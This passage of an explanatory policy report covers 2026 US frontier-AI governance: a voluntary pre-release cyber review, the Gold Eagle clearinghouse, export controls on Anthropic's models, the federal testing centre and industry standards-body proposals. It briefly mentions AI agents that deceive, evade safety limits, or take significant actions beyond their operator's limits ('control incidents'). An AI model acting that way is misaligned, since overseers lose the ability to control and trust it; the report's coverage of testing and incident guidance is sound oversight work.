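Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides based on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. Early access is meant to help the partners strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

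The 30 days in the White House order run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over a month before a general launch.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August to design the tests and the framework, in consultation with the White House and Commerce. Developers have no duties under the review, so they do not have to tell the government about a new model, submit it, wait for a result or fix what the testers find.

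The order also does not settle what officials should do if the tests show that a model is dangerous. Before the planned May signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, citing unnamed sources, that the drafters were postponing that question. The review is also limited to cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under review.

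Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, instead thought its "voluntarism" was a fiction that would give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI. Events the next month gave Thierer's worry more support, although officials did not use the order to restrict releases.

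### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse deals with software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a system. Models such as Mythos can find these flaws, so several organizations may scan the same program while a serious problem elsewhere goes unfixed. The Treasury's task is to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent, and help distribute the patches.

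On 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War work on it with open-source software groups and infrastructure companies. The White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank vulnerabilities from several industries, but gave no figures.

Gold Eagle cannot require companies to fix vulnerabilities. When it began, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A member of Congress had already asked why CISA was not in charge. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, answered that the biggest AI threats were financially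 motivated and that his department would work closely with Bessent.

Banks have a particular reason to be cautious because the Treasury had promised them that the results of their security scans would stay private and away from regulators, while Gold Eagle is supposed to share findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, told American Banker that the biggest risk was handing over sensitive vulnerabilities without knowing who would see them or how they might use them (*The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*). The main legal protections for companies that share such information come from a 2015 law, and when Gold Eagle launched, Congress had authorized them only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

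Gold Eagle was close to what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had requested in 2025, when all three asked the science office for better ways to share information about threats. It also gives frontier developers a reason to work regularly with the Treasury, and it is separate from the review of their models.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them. This was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The department had never applied export controls to AI models and access to them in this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*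 (2026). Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Lutnick's letter was about foreigners, but Anthropic turned the models off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This was probably because a company that sells access online does not usually know each user's nationality and, according to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

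Lutnick feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report based on the letter and relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). The government did not publish the directive, so lawyers first had to analyse it from Anthropic's description, which mentioned only unspecified "national security authorities" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

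Anthropic objected to how Commerce had used the government's power to stop a release, but not to the government having that power. It said such decisions should follow a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the statement.

Anthropic was already at odds with the administration. In February, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The reason Lutnick gave in June was unrelated, but the dispute had left Anthropic with less goodwill to draw on.

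Anthropic's staff negotiated directly with officials, including Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who was also involved in work on the executive order. Mueller reported on 26 June that the talks could delay that work.

Commerce restored access in stages, first authorizing Anthropic to release the model to specific trusted partners. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic said it would turn the models back on the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce acted after the company added more safeguards. If so, the department used a licence requirement to negotiate changes to a model. That is much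 closer than anything in the review to the compulsory approval that the June order disclaimed.

### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic was negotiating, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model on national security grounds, according to a report by The Information that Mueller relays. The request concerned the GPT-5.6 family, which includes Sol. At the end of June, OpenAI offered the models at first only to a small number of trusted partners, and government officials had to approve each one, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

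Both accounts describe a government request, and neither mentions a licence or a legal order. OpenAI may have agreed with the officials' concerns, but Commerce had just taken a rival's best models off the market, so OpenAI also had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

The messages that the cyber office listed in October began weeks before the framework was final, which suggests that officials were using trusted partners before they had rules for doing so. The June order also describes developers and officials selecting partners together, which would give OpenAI more say than if officials approved customers one at a time.

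### A voluntary review alongside compulsory powers

The order rules out licensing only under its section on model review. Another clause preserves the powers departments already have by law, including Commerce's statutory authority over exports. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic without breaching the order. Those who lobbied over the draft in May secured a shorter review, but the wording they were arguing about could not protect a company from Commerce.

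Supporting the review did not protect companies from restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI, which reportedly favoured the May draft, were the two developers whose releases the government restricted in June. The government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models ten days after the company supported the administration's scheme. The simplest explanation is that the two companies' models worried officials the most, and there is no sign that the government was punishing them for their position.

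Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure. The events of June fit that prediction, although Trump had signed the order by then. The review did not exist yet because the agencies had until August to design it. With a working review, officials might have raised their concerns before Anthropic's customers were using the models, but Commerce could still have acted if the two sides disagreed about the result.

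Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by 高, calls the arrangement a soft system of compliance. She argues that companies can in principle decline to take part, but have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Before an August meeting with the companies, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask why it had acted against Anthropic and to request that it replace its changing instructions with clear public rules.

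Companies kept some influence. Anthropic got its models back within 18 days, and OpenAI appears to have avoided a formal order. Both results came from private dealings with a few officials, so a smaller developer could not count on the same treatment. The industry's wish for steadier rules may partly explain its interest in a standards body modelled on FINRA.

### The talks on release standards

On 2 July, the day after Anthropic was due to restore access, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. They could be announced within a week.

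Access abroad was a new issue. Under the June order, officials only help choose trusted partners, but Commerce had just shown that it could bar every foreign user of a model. A company could plan a launch more easily if it knew in advance which customers the government would accept. These talks probably influenced the review framework, because they involved the same companies and many of the same issues, but no public document confirms this.

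The framework was finished by the deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration was discussing next steps with industry (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not say who had seen the final version or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

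The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, met with Cairncross's office at the White House to review the framework. Two people familiar with the meeting said that Trump's advisers had limited the framework to closed models, which users can access only through the developer. For now, the government would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick led the work jointly.

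Developers of open-weight models therefore avoided the review for a while. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. The advantage would grow if the government later extended the review to open models, because smaller developers would have to adapt to terms that their largest competitors had helped to write.

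The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), although officials and laboratories were already using some form of the scheme to clear trusted partners. Officials met the companies that had signed the September accord on 3 December, and by then they were setting dates for internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). As far as public reporting to that date shows, the government had not published the release standards that companies were discussing in July.

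## The government's testing centre and the White House science office

The June order gave the main roles in reviewing frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, although scientists at the Commerce Department's testing centre, a small unit inside NIST, already tested such models before release. Developers knew the centre well, and some asked the government to give it more money. In 2026 the White House removed one of the centre's directors, restricted what it published and, according to press reports, began to direct some of its staff.

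### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, and it started with a budget of $10 million, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, from the little-known reference site EA Crux Project.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The department told the centre to review foreign AI systems and to represent the United States in international talks on AI governance.

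The change added promoting American AI to the centre's technical work. Of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March, two concern security, two concern the spread of American AI at home and abroad, and one is tracking competition with China. The centre still tested models for dangerous abilities and kept respected specialists such as Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the 2025 version of the centre and said that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

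The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump's September order on terminology. The new name probably doesn't change what the centre tests. The Marine Corps' guidance on the order treats "Super Intelligence" as a term for the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

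### What the testing agreements provide

The centre cannot require anyone to provide a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements. NIST announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

By May 2026 the centre had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

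The centre's evaluations are unclassified and focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The results are not necessarily public, because they can include a company's trade secrets. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 the centre published assessments of models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which are Chinese and open-weight. It could download these two without an agreement and owed their developers no confidentiality.

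Developers can also publish what the testers found. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities from the British institute but none from the American centre. The British testers may have found more, or the American results may have stayed private.

A company can lawfully leave its agreement, and the centre cannot make it fix a problem, but companies have practical reasons to stay. Leaving would offend the department that took Anthropic's models offline. According to NIST, the centre has also agreed to support the evaluation of AI models for USAi, the government's shared AI platform, which could matter to any developer that wants federal customers.

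### Two directors and a halt to publication

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director of CAISI for four days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Burns's work there was publicly known, so Commerce had probably not cleared the appointment with the White House.

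Chris Fall took over within weeks. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and was advising the deputy commerce secretary. At about the same time, Lutnick invited Kratsios of the science office and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information and relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the official is right, the White House's role in running the centre began at the invitation of Lutnick, who stood to lose control of it.

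In May the notice about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements disappeared from the centre's website. White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished the June order, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. No report suggests that the agreements ended.

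About a week after Trump signed the order, the same article reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect. Semafor described a broader instruction to stop work that resembled the new review. Later evidence fits the narrower version better. Two people who knew the centre's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing models, and it finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July.

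The instruction also caused friction inside the administration. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had directed a new group to do what the centre already did, according to Hindustan Times. A White House national security memo from the week of the signing named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre.

The centre had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce acted, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so for a company in Anthropic's position, persuading the Treasury secretary was more useful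 than a good test result from the centre.

Despite the halt on publication, the centre released its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the Chinese company Z.ai launched the model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts the Chinese model four to six months behind American ones. A report like this is easier for the administration to publish than one about weaknesses in an American company's product, which may be why it appeared.

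Three days later, Commerce confirmed that Fall had resigned. Officials gave no reason, though one said the appointment had always been understood as temporary. Bennet reports that Raman, who became acting director, had already spent weeks evaluating candidates for the permanent job.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety assessments, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre in November.

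Written protections for the scientists had also weakened. On 19 August Commerce revised its scientific integrity policy and dropped commitments to guard against the suppression, delay or alteration of data, according to a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In another letter, Wyden (2026), the Oregon Democrat, named NIST among the agencies whose data the change could affect. Both letters mainly concerned census and economic statistics, and neither is evidence that anyone interfered with a model evaluation.

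The centre still publishes advice for developers. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The agencies ask companies to report control incidents and near misses to the centre and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

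ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of NIST's industry consortium commented on the guidance before it came out. Companies therefore still had a way to influence the centre's technical work, while its findings on their own models stayed out of public view.

### What companies asked for and what the centre costs

OpenAI was the centre's most visible corporate supporter in 2026. In the week Trump signed the June order, it called in a published policy blueprint for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI and other companies also talked privately with administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

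The request followed similar ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made to the science office in 2025. Google, Microsoft and xAI later signed testing agreements with the centre. These agreements show that the companies are willing to work with the centre, but not how large or powerful they want it to be.

Developers had commercial reasons to prefer the centre. It knows their staff and models, and it has no power to block a release. Analysts told the Journal that companies' launch plans could suffer if national security officials judged a model risky and slowed its deployment. OpenAI's request could be both self-interested and sound, since AI experts outside the companies also consider the centre underfunded. Sacks's warning that a review could slow developers applied to any agency, including the centre.

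The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. By that count, the centre's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the money. It also has more than three times the staff. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the centre's budget at one-eighth of the institute's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

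| Budget or proposal | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Testing centre, money from Congress | 10 million |
| Testing centre, including half of the loan | 15 million |
| House bill to write the centre into law | 20 million |
| Obernolte's estimate of what it needs | About 100 million |
| British AI Security Institute (calculated from the two comparisons) | 80 to 90 million |

Kratsios backed the companies' request in part. At a House hearing in July he told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he named no figure. He said that people who can evaluate frontier models earn far more in industry, and that he wanted an organization able to recruit them for "tours of duty". These short appointments would bring in expertise and move more staff between the developers and the office that tests their models.

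Only Congress can turn that support into a larger regular budget. The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June. The bill would make the centre permanent in law and allow it $20 million a year. Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer reports that a House rule also kept the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by appropriators.

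The bill would protect the centre from abolition by a hostile administration, but it would not oblige anyone to act on a test result. It also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered the Energy, State or War departments, because NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, has a mission of promoting growth, which can conflict with safety testing. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have gone further by having the centre license the private firms that audit developers.

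### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters reported that a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts agree that the centre was being brought closer to the White House, but no public order confirms this.

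The reported plan would give the science office a new kind of authority. NIST lists the office among the bodies the centre coordinates with on evaluation methods, but under the plan Kratsios would supervise people who run the tests. He would share that role with Cairncross. Raman would remain the centre's acting director, and Clayton's Super Intelligence Force would coordinate policy on the same models. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among the Force's four leaders listed in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

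Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode supports their argument, since the centre's tests had little influence when officials elsewhere made the decision. Britain is a partial precedent. Its institute also has no regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers the institute more influential within its government than the American centre.

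Critics fear that the White House could politicize decisions on matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security issue favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

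The events of 2026 give the critics some support. White House officials had already removed a director, taken down a notice and halted publications while the centre formally answered to the Commerce Department. Closer supervision would make such interventions easier to carry out and harder to notice. But there is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result, and the halt on publications did not clearly favour the companies, since OpenAI was lobbying to preserve the centre at the time.

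The move could also affect what the public learns about lobbying, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with White House staff but with few career scientists at NIST. If the three officials joined the White House staff, a lobbyist's arguments to them about testing policy would count as lobbying contacts, but if they stayed on NIST's payroll and reported informally, a company could argue that its conversations with them still did not count.

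Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, doubts that the government has decided what role its own testers should play, now that it is also encouraging the largest companies to hire outside evaluators. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted such firms. A developer can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them, as it can with the centre, but it also chooses which ones to hire.

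## The proposals for an industry-funded standards body

By July 2026 technology executives and Treasury officials were considering an alternative to the underfunded testing centre, in which companies would fund a private body to test frontier models and a federal agency would supervise it. They modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a design that month, and reporters learned of a similar plan that Bessent had helped to develop. In September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began preparing a body of their own without a federal supervisor. By early December none of the three existed.

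### Hassabis's design

On 14 July Hassabis proposed, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that the United States set up a "Standards Body" to test the most capable models before release. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act in Congress instead classifies models by the number of computing operations used to train them. Test scores measure what a model can do more directly, but someone has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply.

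Developers would at first share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Hassabis suggested testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety limits. Testers could also check that developers watermark AI-generated images and that models write out their reasoning in words people can read. Hassabis's proposed review would be much wider than the one in the June order, which allows a similar 30 days but covers only cyber abilities.

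The standards body would write its first evaluations in consultation with developers and revise them perhaps every quarter, dropping those that had become too easy. Later it would write tests that developers had not seen, because a company can tune a model to do well on tests it has already seen. Hassabis also wanted frontier developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, secure their own systems and fund enough safety research.

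Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, since the body would need a lot of computing power and staff whom companies also want to hire. In the essay, he gave board seats to independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority. The board would include winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, alongside members from industry, government and open source.

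The scheme would start as voluntary, but if the tests proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew. Hassabis did not explain who would decide whether the tests met that standard, what would happen if a review ran past 30 days, or which law would keep a failed model off the market. A private body cannot give itself the power to block a model, so the compulsory stage would need the government's backing.

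The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country but would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have the cyber abilities that are worrying today, along with more serious biological and nuclear ones, and be beyond any government's control. He added that the big developers' future closed models would also be dangerous. In August, by contrast, the White House reportedly left open-weight models out of its own review for the time being.

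### Support from rivals

Hassabis had spent months promoting the plan before he published it. According to Axios, he briefed the Trump administration, the heads of other AI companies and European officials, and he described the administration's response as "very positive". On 17 June, five days after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, he attended a working lunch on AI with Trump and Altman at the G7 summit in Évian, France, as shown in a photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. It is unclear whether they discussed a standards body.

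Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg on 17 July that Hassabis would meet policymakers in Washington the following week to lobby for his plan. No public report names the officials he met, and Google's lobbying filings are unlikely to name them.

Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, found that the proposal quickly drew praise. Most of the industry figures who responded called it "thoughtful", and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "important". Altman and the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya also supported it. Fortune (2026) adds Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block, and Aaron Levie of the business software company Box. Dorsey and Levie endorsed a proposal that would put little burden on their own companies, since Block and Box mostly build on other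 companies' models and the tests would apply to those suppliers.

Elon Musk also praised the plan. Press reports had named him among the people who talked Trump out of signing the May order, but he denied it and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign (Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). If his account is true, his support in July was not a change of mind.

The leaders of the three companies closest to the project wanted different kinds of regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the proposals that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman each published within about five weeks:

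- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It could block a model's release from its first day, without a voluntary trial period.
- Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. He wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards, with access to frontier models and markets as the reward for compliance.
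- Hassabis put an industry-funded body between the companies and the government, and postponed compulsion until the tests worked.

All three accepted outside testing before release and wanted the United States to take the lead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's framework "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Testing was easier to agree on than the power to block a release, because a test only produces information. Amodei's agency could have stopped a release, while Hassabis's body, in its first phase, could only have advised against it.

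### The Treasury-backed plan

The plan Eastland and Cook described on 17 July would create an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models and report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. Their account relies on anonymous sources familiar with the matter, and the Treasury did not immediately respond to their questions. Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and one source said Trump had not yet reviewed it. Wiles usually joined a policy debate only when it carried political risk for the president and required coordination among many officials, so her involvement suggests the plan was no longer just an idea within the Treasury.

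The plan would have given banks a much larger role than Hassabis's design did. Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled attacks, and AI companies wanted more consistent treatment after the June restrictions. The plan would have let both industries help set safety standards. This suited Bessent, whose involvement in AI policy had begun with the banks' warnings about Mythos.

The choice of the SEC was less obvious. OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held in July, though each was considering going public within a year. Going public would subject them to the SEC's disclosure rules, but it would not give the agency expertise in biological weapons or a legal basis for judging models. Eastland and Cook reported that it was unclear who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would require and what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies. They considered the plan closer to the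 voluntary review in the June order than to the export controls on Anthropic, so the regulator might not have been able to block anything.

It is hard to tell how much the Treasury took from Hassabis. He had been briefing the administration for months, and his design and the Treasury's are broadly alike. But the Treasury's plan reached the chief of staff within three days of his essay, so officials had almost certainly begun work before he published it. The Treasury also deals regularly with financial regulators and could have thought of FINRA on its own.

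Officials sped up their work to give the industry more clarity after the release of Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot, caused AI-related shares to fall. But David Sacks, who still advised Trump informally on technology, called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models.

### Why the draft order stalled

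Officials turned the idea into a draft executive order, which the administration circulated internally for several weeks before progress stopped. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, citing two people who had seen a draft, that the order called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that produce the most advanced models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) describes a public-private organization that would supervise the release of models.

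Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump about the proposal in the week of 17 August. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) relays a senior White House official's account to Business Insider that Trump made the call, and that Zuckerberg objected to the regulator but did not ask him to scrap it. Zuckerberg argued that its appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. That request could matter almost as much as a veto, since the appointees would help decide how hard the tests were and what to do about a failure.

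Accounts of the stall differ. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information, attributes it to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which draws on the same reporting, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both may be right, as complaints from two executives with direct access to Trump would strengthen the case of any official who already had doubts. The call with Zuckerberg also came shortly before reports of the stall, but according to the best account of it he asked for friendly appointees, and The News International described the proposal as still alive on 4 September.

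Huang had commercial reasons to be wary. Nvidia sells chips to a wide range of developers, so a rule that discouraged some of them from building large models could reduce its sales. Hess reports that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models that August, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies.

The administration never came close to creating a conventional government regulator. On 4 September Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would run both models under consideration, and that every binding review Washington had proposed had become voluntary. According to The Information's sources, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. This gave Meta and Nvidia some leverage, because a consensus of the whole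 industry would have to include them.

### The companies' own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed sources.

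Those details appeared on 24 September in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies tentatively planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight, although some company representatives hoped for a relationship with the government later.

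According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would support outside organizations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how the companies' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice. That could be useful, because a promise to test a model "adequately" is vague until someone specifies the tests.

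The working group disagreed about whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and wanted the authority to run additional evaluations. 李 reports that the group had not worked out how the two would divide the work or avoid duplicating it. If companies fund their own tester, officials could find it harder to persuade Congress to pay for a public one, though OpenAI was lobbying for a stronger government testing centre as recently as June.

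The companies seem to have wanted candidates who would reassure both parties. For chief executive, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, Trump's former AI adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the government's testing centre who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been in contention. Christiano's candidacy raises a problem of independence, because he would advise a body that sets standards for OpenAI while holding roles at OpenAI's foundation and the government's testing centre.

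The same companies had already founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft. SAFA would be more directly involved in testing and evaluation. One person who had worked on the Forum doubted that another organization would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution.

### How the three designs compare

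| Question | Hassabis's proposal | Treasury-backed plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founds it? | The US government | The Trump administration, by executive order | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Unclear | Presumably the companies; no report gives details |
| Who governs it? | A board with an independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | Unclear; AI and financial firms would help set standards | Undecided; the companies had drawn up candidates for senior posts |
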